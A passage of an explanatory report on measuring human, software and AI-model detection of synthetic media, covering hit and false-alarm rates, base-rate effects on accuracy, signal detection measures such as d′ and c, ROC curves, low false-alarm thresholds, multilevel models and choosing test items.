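# Measuring how well people and machines detect synthetic media

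## What a detection study measures, and why accuracy alone misleads

Synthetic media are images, video, audio and text that an AI system has produced or substantially altered. All other media are authentic, such as a photograph from a camera, a recording of a real voice or an essay that a person wrote. The AI model that produces a synthetic item is its generator. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio clip made to pass as a recording of a real person or event. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same definition of synthetic media but also includes content produced or altered by algorithms other than AI.

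The boundary between authentic and synthetic media is sometimes unclear. If someone uses AI to remove one lamp post from a photograph, most of the picture is still authentic, and people can reasonably disagree about how to classify it. Text has the same problem. The commercial detector Pangram labels a document as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. *Frontier models need only one text*, a 2026 comparison of text judges, uses benchmarks with a different rule, so it does not score Pangram on documents that express human ideas in AI prose.

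In a detection study, a judge tries to tell which items in a set are synthetic. Most headlines are about ordinary viewers and readers. Das's data note for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that US adults identified pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Other studies test trained examiners, a much smaller group of forensic specialists who analyse disputed recordings professionally. Others test detectors, software that judges from the content alone whether an item is synthetic, usually after training on labelled examples. According to NIST, some detectors look for visible slips such as mismatched earrings or implausible blinking, and others for statistical traces that no viewer could see. The newest judges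 are general AI models, chatbots that are given the same question without any training for the task.

Some studies test several of these judges on the same material. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) compares human reviewers, seven traditional detectors, general models without extra training in detection, and general models with it. Performance also varies a lot among judges of the same kind. Of the six general models that *Beyond Generation* (2026) tests on images of faces, some do well and others score barely above 50%.

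All these judges work from what they see, hear or read. Other techniques rely on deliberate marks, such as a watermark hidden in the pixels or a signed record of a file's origin and edits. EU law now requires generators to mark their output, and those already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Checking for a mark shows only whether the mark is there. An item without one may still be synthetic, and someone then has to judge it from its content, which is the task detection studies measure.

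### Four outcomes and two rates

Scoring a judge requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each test item is synthetic or authentic. Researchers usually get it by making the items themselves. For *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), students in a psychology course wrote short chat messages in German, and AI models then wrote messages on the same topics. The "AI" labels are certain and the "human" labels nearly certain. Laubrock traced each student message to a submission but could not rule out that a student had used a chatbot.

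Researchers can also estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on text from before AI writing tools were common. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over web pages collected from 2021 onwards. It flagged about 1.1% of the .com pages from early 2021, and nearly all of those flags must be mistakes because ChatGPT was released well over a year later.

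Once the ground truth is in hand, every answer falls into one of four boxes.

| | Judge answers "synthetic" | Judge answers "authentic" |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is synthetic** | Hit | Miss |
| **Item is authentic** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that the judge calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate is the share of authentic items that the judge calls synthetic. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so these two rates determine the other two.

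Machine-learning papers call the hit rate "recall" or the "true positive rate", and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". What these terms mean depends on which answer a study counts as positive, so that is worth checking. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study of 24 viewers, treats authentic as the positive class, so its recall of 0.88 is the share of authentic clips that viewers accepted, and its "false positives" are fakes they accepted as authentic. If synthetic is the positive class, as is more common, those fakes are misses and the viewers' false-alarm rate is 12%.

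Neither rate means much without the other. The wording suggests that the 54% from Das is a hit rate, which has no fixed chance level, even though the note describes the figure as close to chance. If the same people also call 54% of real photographs AI-generated, they cannot tell the two apart. If they call only 10% of real photographs AI-generated, they discriminate fairly well but are reluctant to answer "AI". *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* gives a clear example of detectors failing to tell real from generated. The study collected 633 generated videos that five human reviewers in a row had taken for real. With the threshold set so that 5% of authentic videos were flagged, the seven traditional detectors caught an average of 4.4% of the generated ones, about the same as flagging videos at random.

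A false-alarm rate is also not enough on its own. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one freely available text detector flags 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh, which makes it unusable for a teacher whatever its hit rate. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents, and the general model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. A detector that labelled everything "human" would do as well on this measure, so these results are meaningful only alongside a hit rate.

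### What accuracy hides

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, counting both hits and correct rejections. Most claims about detection rely on it, but it combines two kinds of error that have quite different consequences.

In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors and 271 people on the same silent five-second clips. The table below covers 40 clips from the most advanced generators in the study and 40 authentic clips. Its counts follow from the paper's reported recall and precision. Precision is the share of items called synthetic that really are.

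| Judge | Hits (of 40) | False alarms (of 40) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers, ratings averaged per clip | 19 | 0 | 47.5% | 0% | 74% |
| UCF (detector) | 10 | 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 56% |
| Meso4Inception (detector) | 32 | 27 | 80% | 67.5% | 56% |
| MesoNet (detector) | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

UCF and Meso4Inception each classified 45 of the 80 clips correctly, and with so few clips neither score is clearly better than guessing. Their accuracy is the same, but in use they would fail in opposite ways. UCF called 15 clips synthetic and missed most of the fakes, while Meso4Inception called 59 clips synthetic, including two thirds of the genuine ones.

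MesoNet caught every fake because it called every clip synthetic. The paper's text describes MesoNet's precision and recall as perfect, but its results put precision at 50%, which any detector gets by flagging every clip in a test that is half synthetic. Ranking by hit rate alone would put MesoNet first, well ahead of the human viewers, who missed more than half of the fakes but never called a real clip synthetic.

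MesoNet's 50% accuracy is also an accident of how the researchers composed the test. The base rate is the share of items that are in fact synthetic, and here it was one half. Suppose instead that a judge gives the same answer to every one of 1,000 items:

| Answer to every item | Items in the test | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Synthetic" | 500 synthetic, 500 authentic | 500 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
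| "Synthetic" | 20 synthetic, 980 authentic | 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% |
| "Authentic" | 20 synthetic, 980 authentic | 0 | 0 | 0% | 98% |

None of these judges needs to look at a single item, and one of them is 98% accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to judges who do look. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Then

accuracy = *b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *F*)

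The base rate, the share of items that are synthetic, determines how much each kind of item counts toward accuracy. If UCF and Meso4Inception kept the rates in the table above but only 2% of the clips were synthetic, UCF would be 86% accurate and Meso4Inception 33%. With the same rates and 90% of the clips synthetic, Meso4Inception would be more accurate, at 75% to UCF's 31%.

Real-world base rates vary widely. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found that 0.052% were AI-generated. For searches in Spain, Germany and Poland, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports synthetic imagery in about 25% of the top results on TikTok and about 5% on Instagram. Hany Farid, a forensic examiner, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting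 deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.

For text, a Pew study by Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026. The share was over a third among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites. A month later, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share at about 24% of pages. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but the Pew figure is the share of English pages it flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues cover all languages, add a second detector for English and correct for the errors of both. Outside the laboratory there is no ground truth, so even the web's base rate is uncertain by a factor of about two. Still, few of these places resemble a test in which half the items are synthetic. The base rate also affects how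 far anyone should trust a single flag.

### Separate numbers for telling apart and for leaning

Engineers and psychologists faced this problem long before deepfakes. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the subject with radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide which flickers on a screen were aircraft and which were noise. An operator who reported every flicker would never miss a plane, but would also report the noise. In the 1950s, a group at the University of Michigan developed a theory of such decisions. Acoustics Today (2021) recounts that Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and that Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, Swets, then a new assistant professor there, helped extend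 the theory to human decisions generally and eventually to medical diagnosis.

Signal detection theory splits a judgement into two parts, which Landy describes in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*. First, everything the observer notices adds up to a single quantity of evidence. This quantity varies from one occasion to the next and tends to be larger when the signal is present, but its ranges with and without the signal overlap. Second, the observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds some cut-off. For synthetic media, the signal is "this item is synthetic". A better judge's evidence for synthetic and authentic items lies further apart. Moving the cut-off changes how willing a judge is to say "synthetic" but not how well the judge can tell the two apart.

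Sensitivity and response bias are both calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for synthetic items and for authentic items. A d′ of zero means the judge can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures response bias, and is negative when the judge leans toward "synthetic" and positive when the judge leans toward "authentic". For the two detectors with identical accuracy, Hasan and colleagues report a d′ of 0.48 for UCF and 0.39 for Meso4Inception, so both are about equally poor at telling the clips apart. Their criteria are 0.91 and −0.65, which means UCF leans toward "authentic" and Meso4Inception toward "synthetic".

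Leaning toward one answer can be reasonable. Landy explains that an ideal observer demands stronger evidence before saying "yes" when signals are rare, and weaker evidence when a miss would be very harmful. Airport baggage screeners face both pressures, since bombs are extremely rare and missing one is a disaster. People are also poor at finding the best cut-off when one kind of item is much more common than the other.

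Pilot work by Laubrock shows how much a hit rate can conceal. Four commercial AI models judged the German chat messages, and none of them labelled more than 16% of the AI-written ones as AI. By that measure, all four look equally poor at detection, but their confidence ratings show that they differ. When one AI message and one human message were paired at random, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the AI message as more likely to be AI-written in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the test. It could often distinguish the two but was strongly biased toward answering "human". The smaller GPT-5.4-mini rated the AI message higher in only 20% to 34% of pairs, which is worse than chance. A bias toward "human" cannot explain that result, because it affects every message alike; the model tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI messages.

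From here on, "sensitivity" means d′. In medicine it means the hit rate, the share of sick patients whom a test picks up, and Visokay and colleagues use it in that sense for their text detectors. The two measures can differ greatly. On the clips from Hasan and colleagues, MesoNet has a hit rate of 100% and a d′ of zero.

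## Calculating sensitivity and response bias

A spreadsheet can calculate d′ and c from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The formulas come from a model with two overlapping bell curves.

### Two bell curves and a cut-off

In signal detection theory, calculating sensitivity and bias requires an assumption about how the evidence that a viewer compares with the cut-off is distributed. The standard version assumes that the values for authentic clips follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that those for synthetic clips follow a second normal distribution of the same width, shifted toward "synthetic".

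The scale of the evidence is arbitrary, so Landy sets the average for authentic items at 0 and measures the evidence in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The average for synthetic items is then d′. The false-alarm rate is the area under the authentic curve above the cut-off, and the hit rate is the area under the synthetic curve above it.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates show where the cut-off falls on each. The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below its average, so z(50%) is 0. z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The function is NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in the statistics language R.

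Take an observer with 80% hits and 40% false alarms. Since 40% of the authentic curve lies above the cut-off, the cut-off is 0.253 standard deviations above the authentic average. Since 80% of the synthetic curve lies above it, it is also 0.842 below the synthetic average. The two averages are therefore 0.253 + 0.842 = 1.095 apart, or about 1.10. In general,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

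The criterion c is the distance from the point midway between the two averages to the cut-off:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here the midpoint is at about 0.55 and the cut-off at about 0.25, so c is −0.29 and the observer leans toward answering "synthetic". An observer whose cut-off is at the midpoint has a c of 0 and misses synthetic items at the same rate as they wrongly flag authentic ones.

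The next table gives the results for this observer, A, and two others, on a test in which half the items are synthetic.

| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| C | 95% | 60% | 67.5% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

Suppose B takes a course on spotting deepfakes and then performs like A. B's hit rate rises from 60% to 80%, so the organisers could truthfully advertise that their course "raises deepfake detection by 20 points". But B's false alarms also double and d′ does not change, so B is no better at telling fake clips from real ones. A warning that most of the clips were fake might have had the same effect. If the course had instead made A perform like B, the organisers could have advertised that it halves false accusations, but d′ would again be unchanged.

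Observer C has the lowest accuracy of the three but the highest sensitivity. With the same d′ and no bias, C would be right about 76% of the time. C loses more than eight percentage points of accuracy by answering "synthetic" too readily, so training should work on C's cut-off before teaching new visual clues.

Accuracy also relies on an assumption. Two observers get the same accuracy whenever the gap between their hit rate and false-alarm rate is the same, which assumes that moving the cut-off always changes both rates by the same amount. With bell curves, this is roughly true when the cut-off is near the midpoint between them and increasingly wrong as it moves away.

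How much this matters in practice depends on how much bias varies. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyses fourteen experiments in which 2,349 people judged whether speakers were lying. Percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, so in a balanced test where everyone has a similar bias, accuracy will usually put the conditions in the right order. It fails when the conditions differ in bias, which training courses and warnings may well cause. The paper also notes that performance can be poor in absolute terms yet statistically well above chance. An unbiased judge who is right 54% of the time has a d′ of only 0.20, but a study with enough answers can show convincingly that it isn't zero.

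### Signs, and an older measure of bias

The sign of c can depend on which stimulus counts as the signal and where zero is set. In *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, a hit means calling a truthful video truthful. Treating lies as the signal instead would leave d′ unchanged but reverse the sign of c. Landy measures the cut-off from the average of the no-signal curve. In a worked example with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials, that gives a c of 0.385. Measuring from the midpoint between the two curves, as this report does, gives −0.20 for the same observer. Anyone comparing c across papers should recalculate it from the hit and false-alarm rates.

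Some papers report β instead. β is the height of the synthetic curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the authentic curve, so it measures how strongly the evidence must favour "synthetic" before the observer gives that answer. A value of 1 means no bias. Observer A's β is 0.72 and observer B's is 1.38. For two bell curves of equal width,

ln β = c × d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. β therefore depends on sensitivity as well as on where the observer puts the cut-off. If d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 however strongly the observer leans.

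This can mislead even the people who run the study. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in online groups of three, some of which included undisclosed AI agents. Each participant then judged whether each teammate was human or AI. The hit rate was 31.7%, the false-alarm rate 27.6% and d′ 0.117. The paper reports a β of 1.065 and describes it as a slight tendency toward answering "human". But the hit and false-alarm rates give a c of about +0.54, nearly twice observer B's. This is partly because "not sure" answers count as failures to say "AI", but without them c is still about +0.37.

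### Rates of 0% and 100%

The formulas fail when an observer has no false alarms or catches every fake, because z(0%) is minus infinity and z(100%) is plus infinity. This happens often in small tests. An observer who raises no false alarms on 20 authentic clips would probably raise one if tested on enough clips, so the true rate is presumably small rather than zero.

There are two common repairs. The first replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items behind the rate, and leaves all other rates alone. The second is the log-linear correction, which adds half an answer to each of the four boxes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any of them is empty:

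hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (synthetic items + 1)

false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) / (authentic items + 1)

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2*N*) rule by simulating observers whose true d′ was known, 10,000 times for each combination of settings. The log-linear correction was usually more accurate, and on average it always underestimated d′ slightly. The 1/(2*N*) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the 1/(2*N*) rule gave an average of 3.12, against 2.98 for the log-linear correction. Both corrections were inaccurate when bias was extreme. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who flagged 95% of the no-signal items, the 1/(2*N*) rule gave an average of only 0.56 after 100 trials.

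The log-linear correction changes d′ little for ordinary data, moving it from 1.17 to 1.15 in Landy's example. When a count is zero, such as the number of false alarms, the corrected d′ depends heavily on the number of items, so readers need the raw counts to interpret it. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, viewers' averaged ratings caught 19 of 40 advanced fakes with no false alarms among 40 real clips, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. Catching 190 of 400 fakes with no false alarms among 400 real clips would give the same rates but a d′ of about 3.0.

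### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A yes-or-no answer gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Asking how sure the observer is gives several pairs from the same items, because the researcher can place the cut-off after any step of the scale. Suppose an observer rates 100 synthetic and 100 authentic clips like this:

| Rating | Synthetic clips | Authentic clips | Hit rate, counting this rating and those above as "synthetic" | False-alarm rate on the same count |
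|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely synthetic | 29 | 5 | 29% | 5% |
| Probably synthetic | 31 | 15 | 60% | 20% |
| Unsure | 20 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Probably authentic | 15 | 30 | 95% | 70% |
| Surely authentic | 5 | 30 | 100% | 100% |

The second row matches observer B's results and the third row matches observer A's. The two observers could be the same person on different days, treating "unsure" as authentic on one day and as synthetic on the other. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from radar engineering. Better discrimination bends the curve toward the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 0%. A change in bias only moves the observer along the curve. For someone who can't discriminate at all, the curve is the diagonal.

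Ratings also reduce the need for corrections. Hautus notes that trained participants rarely produce rates of 0 or 1 at every step of the scale, and that researchers can usually merge neighbouring steps when this happens.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.77. The smooth curve through them gives about 0.78, because the straight lines run slightly below it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen authentic one, with ties counting as half. The shares of message pairs that Laubrock reports for chatbots, such as 69% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, are also AUCs, though described differently.

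This meaning leads directly to the link with d′. Draw one item from each bell curve and subtract the authentic value from the synthetic one. The difference averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because two independent sources of variation add up. The synthetic item gets the higher value whenever the difference is positive, so for curves of equal width

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A d′ of 1.10 gives 0.78.

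### When the two curves differ in width

Synthetic items may well vary more than authentic ones. For example, one generated clip may show a hand with six fingers while another has no visible fault. If synthetic items do vary more, their curve is wider and the formula for d′ no longer separates sensitivity from bias.

Suppose the authentic curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the synthetic curve, centred 1.5 higher, has a standard deviation of 1.5. With a lax cut-off that gives 40% false alarms, the observer catches about 80% of the fakes, and the usual formula gives a d′ of 1.08. With a strict cut-off that gives 5% false alarms, the same observer catches 46%, and the formula gives 1.55. The d′ rises by almost half although only the observer's caution has changed. A warning about false accusations could produce that rise, and a researcher with a single pair of rates per condition would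 report that the warning had made people better at detecting fakes.

A single hit rate and false-alarm rate cannot show whether the two bell curves have equal widths, but ratings can, because they give a pair of rates for each cut-off. Landy describes plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for each pair. If the widths are equal, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. If they differ, the slope is the standard deviation of the authentic curve divided by that of the synthetic curve, here 1/1.5 or about 0.67. A study that finds a slope other than 1 can report the AUC, which for this observer is 0.80 whatever the cut-off, or convert it into d<sub>a</sub>, which equals √2 × z(AUC) and is the same as d′ when the widths are equal.

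Some researchers try to avoid the assumption by using A′ (pronounced "A-prime"), which they often describe as non-parametric, meaning that it assumes nothing about the shape of the curves. A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point by averaging the largest and smallest areas that a reasonable curve through that point could have. But one point doesn't determine the rest of the ROC curve, so any formula for the area has to assume a shape, and that shape implies something about the underlying evidence.

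Among observers with equal-width bell curves and the same d′ of 1.39, A′ falls from 0.84 without bias to 0.81 for observer C, who has 60% false alarms, and 0.76 for someone with 90% false alarms. If the bell-curve assumption is correct, bias lowers A′ even though discrimination is unchanged. If the assumption is wrong, bias may distort d′ in a similar way, and only data from further cut-offs can show which measure to trust. An AUC from ratings or from a detector's scores avoids this problem because the data themselves trace out the curve.

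### Two items at a time

In some studies, observers see a synthetic and an authentic item side by side and choose which is synthetic. This design, called two-item forced choice, prevents observers from favoring the answer "synthetic", because exactly one item in each pair is synthetic. The percentage correct is therefore easier to interpret, but the task is also easier because observers can use evidence from both items for each answer.

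The ideal strategy is to pick whichever item looks more synthetic, and the probability of being right is then the AUC. The observer with a d′ of 1.10, who scores about 71% on single items at best, will score 78% on pairs. Someone who compared the two percentages might conclude that the second study had used worse fakes. To put the results on one scale, convert the forced-choice score with

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

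If a paper reports a d′ calculated from pairs by treating "the left one" as the signal, the value is too large by a factor of √2 (about 1.41). Dividing by that factor makes it comparable with values from single-item studies.

Forced choice isn't free of bias either. People often favour one position, such as the second of two clips shown one after the other, and Landy notes that they also tend to detect a signal better in one position than in the other. Randomising the positions and reporting the results for each shows how large these effects are. Outside the laboratory, though, people rarely have a genuine video to compare with a suspicious one.

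### Hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

Most detectors produce a score, so researchers can plot a full ROC curve for each one. Papers used to summarise the curve by its AUC, but many now report the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate instead, often written "TPR@1%FPR". *AEyeDE* (2026), which presents a detector for AI-written text, gives the usual reason: in academic and forensic settings, falsely accusing a human writer is unacceptable, so only performance at a very low false-alarm rate matters for real use.

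A fixed false-alarm rate also makes detectors comparable. Scores from different detectors have no common scale, so the same threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from the RAID benchmark showing that, at a threshold of 0.5, the detector GLTR wrongly flags 99.3% of human texts, while Binoculars flags essentially none. At a threshold of 0.95, GLTR's false-alarm rate falls to 0.05%. *Who Writes What* therefore sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of human texts, then compares how much AI text each one catches.

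The AUC is a poor guide to performance at such thresholds because it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and the region below 1% is only a hundredth of the plot's width. In principle, a detector could catch nothing until its false-alarm rate passed 1%, catch everything after that, and still have an AUC of 0.99. This could happen if a few human texts, perhaps formulaic ones, scored higher than every AI text.

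Even with well-behaved bell curves of equal width, an impressive AUC can go with a modest hit rate:

| d′ | AUC | Best accuracy in a balanced test | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% | 95% |

Perrone and Romano (2026) show in *ARB* that real detectors depart from these values in both directions. They started with 1,800 human texts (news reports, stories and web pages), had four AI models write on the same topics, and then had the models rewrite both the human texts and their own. The table gives some of their results.

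| Detector | Text to be caught | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | Written by AI | 0.990 | 91% |
| Binoculars | Written by AI | 0.983 | 94% |
| FastDetectGPT | Written by AI, then rewritten by the same AI | 0.971 | 78% |
| Binoculars | Written by AI, then rewritten by the same AI | 0.952 | 83% |
| RADAR | Written by AI | 0.913 | 67% |
| FastDetectGPT | Written by a person, then rewritten by AI | 0.874 | 31% |

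The detector with an AUC of 0.874 doesn't look much worse than the one with 0.913, but its hit rate is less than half as high. The ranking can also reverse. On AI text that the same model had rewritten, FastDetectGPT has the higher AUC but Binoculars catches more, and both differences are larger than the margins of error. Their ROC curves cross, so which detector is better depends on how many false accusations the user will accept. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), another benchmark of text detectors, also found that detectors with similar AUCs sometimes performed differently at low false-alarm rates, and that a gap in AUC sometimes made no practical difference.

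A hit rate at 1% false alarms also has a weakness, because it depends on the few authentic items with the highest scores. Perrone and Romano compared each set of AI texts with 600 human ones, so six human texts determine the threshold. With 100 human texts, only one would determine it. The deepfake test by Hasan and colleagues had 40 authentic clips, which is too few to measure a false alarm rate of 1%.

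It also matters whether researchers set the threshold on the test items or beforehand on other material, as a detector's users must. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* set its thresholds on one set of human-written Kazakh passages and checked them on another. For the detectors that needed no training, the false-alarm rate on the new passages was between 0.6% and 1.4%. The rate shifted more, to 2.2%, for a simple classifier based on 23 surface features, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths. This classifier had an AUC of 0.979 and missed about a fifth of the machine-written passages.

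### Many people, many items

The calculation so far has been for one observer. A study with 200 participants can either pool all their answers and calculate a single d′, or calculate a d′ for each person and average them. The two methods can give quite different results.

Pooling responses from people with different biases can underestimate their sensitivity and hide their biases. For example, observer C has 95% hits and 60% false alarms, while a more cautious observer has 40% hits and 5% false alarms. Both have a d′ of 1.39, and their biases are equal and opposite. If they judge the same number of items, their pooled rates are 67.5% hits and 32.5% false alarms, which give a d′ of 0.91 and a c of exactly 0.

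Averaging individual values avoids that mistake but needs a reasonable number of answers per person. The participants in the experiment by Yan and colleagues judged only two teammates each. An individual d′ can be calculated only for those with one human and one AI teammate, and under the log-linear correction it can only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35. The paper reports an average individual d′ of −0.012, compared with 0.117 for the pooled answers, and concludes that there was no hidden minority of good detectors. The average supports the view that people in general were close to chance, but two answers per person are far too few to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one.

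Even with more answers, calculating d′ for each person and then using those values in an ordinary statistical test can cause errors. *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* examined this common procedure in three simulation studies. The corrections for rates of 0 and 1 distorted the estimates of both d′ and c, in ways that depended on the numbers of people and trials and on the true values. They also made the tests show differences between conditions too often when there were none.

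Items are a second source of error, which many studies ignore. Nearly everyone may judge a real video with waxy lighting to be synthetic. Similarly, *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) points out that some speakers seem dishonest whether or not they are lying, and that a few such speakers can create an apparent effect in a study with few recordings. If 1,000 people judge the same ten fakes, their 10,000 answers show very precisely how people respond to those ten, but much less about how they would respond to others.

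Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a model that analyses every single answer and allows for both people and items. It starts from the two formulas for d′ and c, rewritten as one equation. Let *x* be +½ for a synthetic item and −½ for an authentic one. Then

z(probability of answering "synthetic") = −c + d′ × *x*

Statisticians call this a probit regression. For a synthetic item the right-hand side is −c + d′/2, which is z of the hit rate, and for an authentic one it is −c − d′/2, which is z of the false-alarm rate. The model then adds terms for the individual person and item:

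z(probability that person *i* answers "synthetic" to item *j*) = −(c + *u*<sub>i</sub>) + (d′ + *v*<sub>i</sub>) × *x*<sub>j</sub> + *w*<sub>j</sub>

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> is how far this person's bias differs from the average, *v*<sub>i</sub> is how far their sensitivity differs, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is how far this item shifts everyone toward answering "synthetic". These terms are random effects, meaning that the model treats the people and the items as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. To compare a trained group with an untrained one, the researcher adds a term for training and another for training multiplied by *x*. The coefficient of the first measures the change in bias, and that of the second measures the change in sensitivity. For the course that turned B into A, the first coefficient would be nonzero and the second would be zero.

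The model estimates the sensitivity of people with few answers partly from everyone else's data. If someone catches all five fakes they see, it estimates a sensitivity somewhat above the group's average rather than an infinite one, so no correction for extreme rates is necessary. In the simulations of *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses*, models of this kind recovered the true values almost without bias and kept false positives at the intended level. Free software for fitting them includes the R packages brms and mesdt, and Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, offers another tutorial. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of how people judge true and false headlines, already uses the method to separate discrimination from bias.

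Accounting for variation between items can change a study's conclusions. In the first study of *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, the researchers found support for their hypotheses when they averaged over the videos, but not when they treated the videos as a random sample. Later studies with more powerful designs found support under the stricter analysis. Averaging had therefore concealed that the first study had too little evidence to establish its result, even though the result was not false.

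The d′ from such a model describes a typical person judging a typical item, because the model separates out the variation between people and between items. A pooled d′ includes that variation as extra noise and is therefore smaller, so comparing papers that use different kinds of d′ requires care. If the items' pull *w*<sub>j</sub> has a standard deviation of 1 and people don't differ, a d′ of 1.41 in the model corresponds to a pooled d′ of 1.00 for the same answers.

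## Choosing the test items, the participants and the conditions

Even a correctly calculated d′ describes only the items, people and viewing conditions that produced it. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) gathers nine earlier studies of deepfake faces, and in many of them untrained viewers performed close to chance. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), participants recognised 85.7% of the real portraits and 84.7% of the AI-generated ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. Progress in generators can't explain the gap, because these AI-generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, which are years newer than StyleGAN2, the 2020 face generator used in one of the near-chance results. Differences in how researchers choose items and run the test can determine whether people score near chance or classify most images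 correctly.

### Ground truth on both sides

Researchers can be sure that an item is synthetic if they generated it themselves. It has become harder to be sure that an item is authentic, because a picture downloaded today from a stock library or a social network may have been made by a generator.

Researchers can reduce the risk of labelling synthetic images as real by tracing each image to its origin. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 149 photographs online and confirmed details such as the creation date, photographer and publisher. Researchers can also use images from before image generators were in wide use. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, took real pictures from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images that dates from 2021.

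A few wrong labels matter most when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of authentic ones, but 2% of the test images labeled authentic are synthetic. Its measured false-alarm rate will be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 2.8%, and nearly two thirds of the images counted as false alarms will be synthetic ones that it flagged correctly.

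A study that includes partly synthetic items should report them separately. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed answers to a public quiz from Microsoft. Some of the images that the quiz counted as AI-generated were real photographs in which a generator had replaced one object, a technique called inpainting. Players got fewer than half of these right, though "real" was a defensible answer.

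### Matching the two sets

Old photographs solve the labelling problem, but they may differ from new synthetic images in camera quality, fashion and file format. A judge can then score well by noticing these differences without knowing anything about synthetic media.

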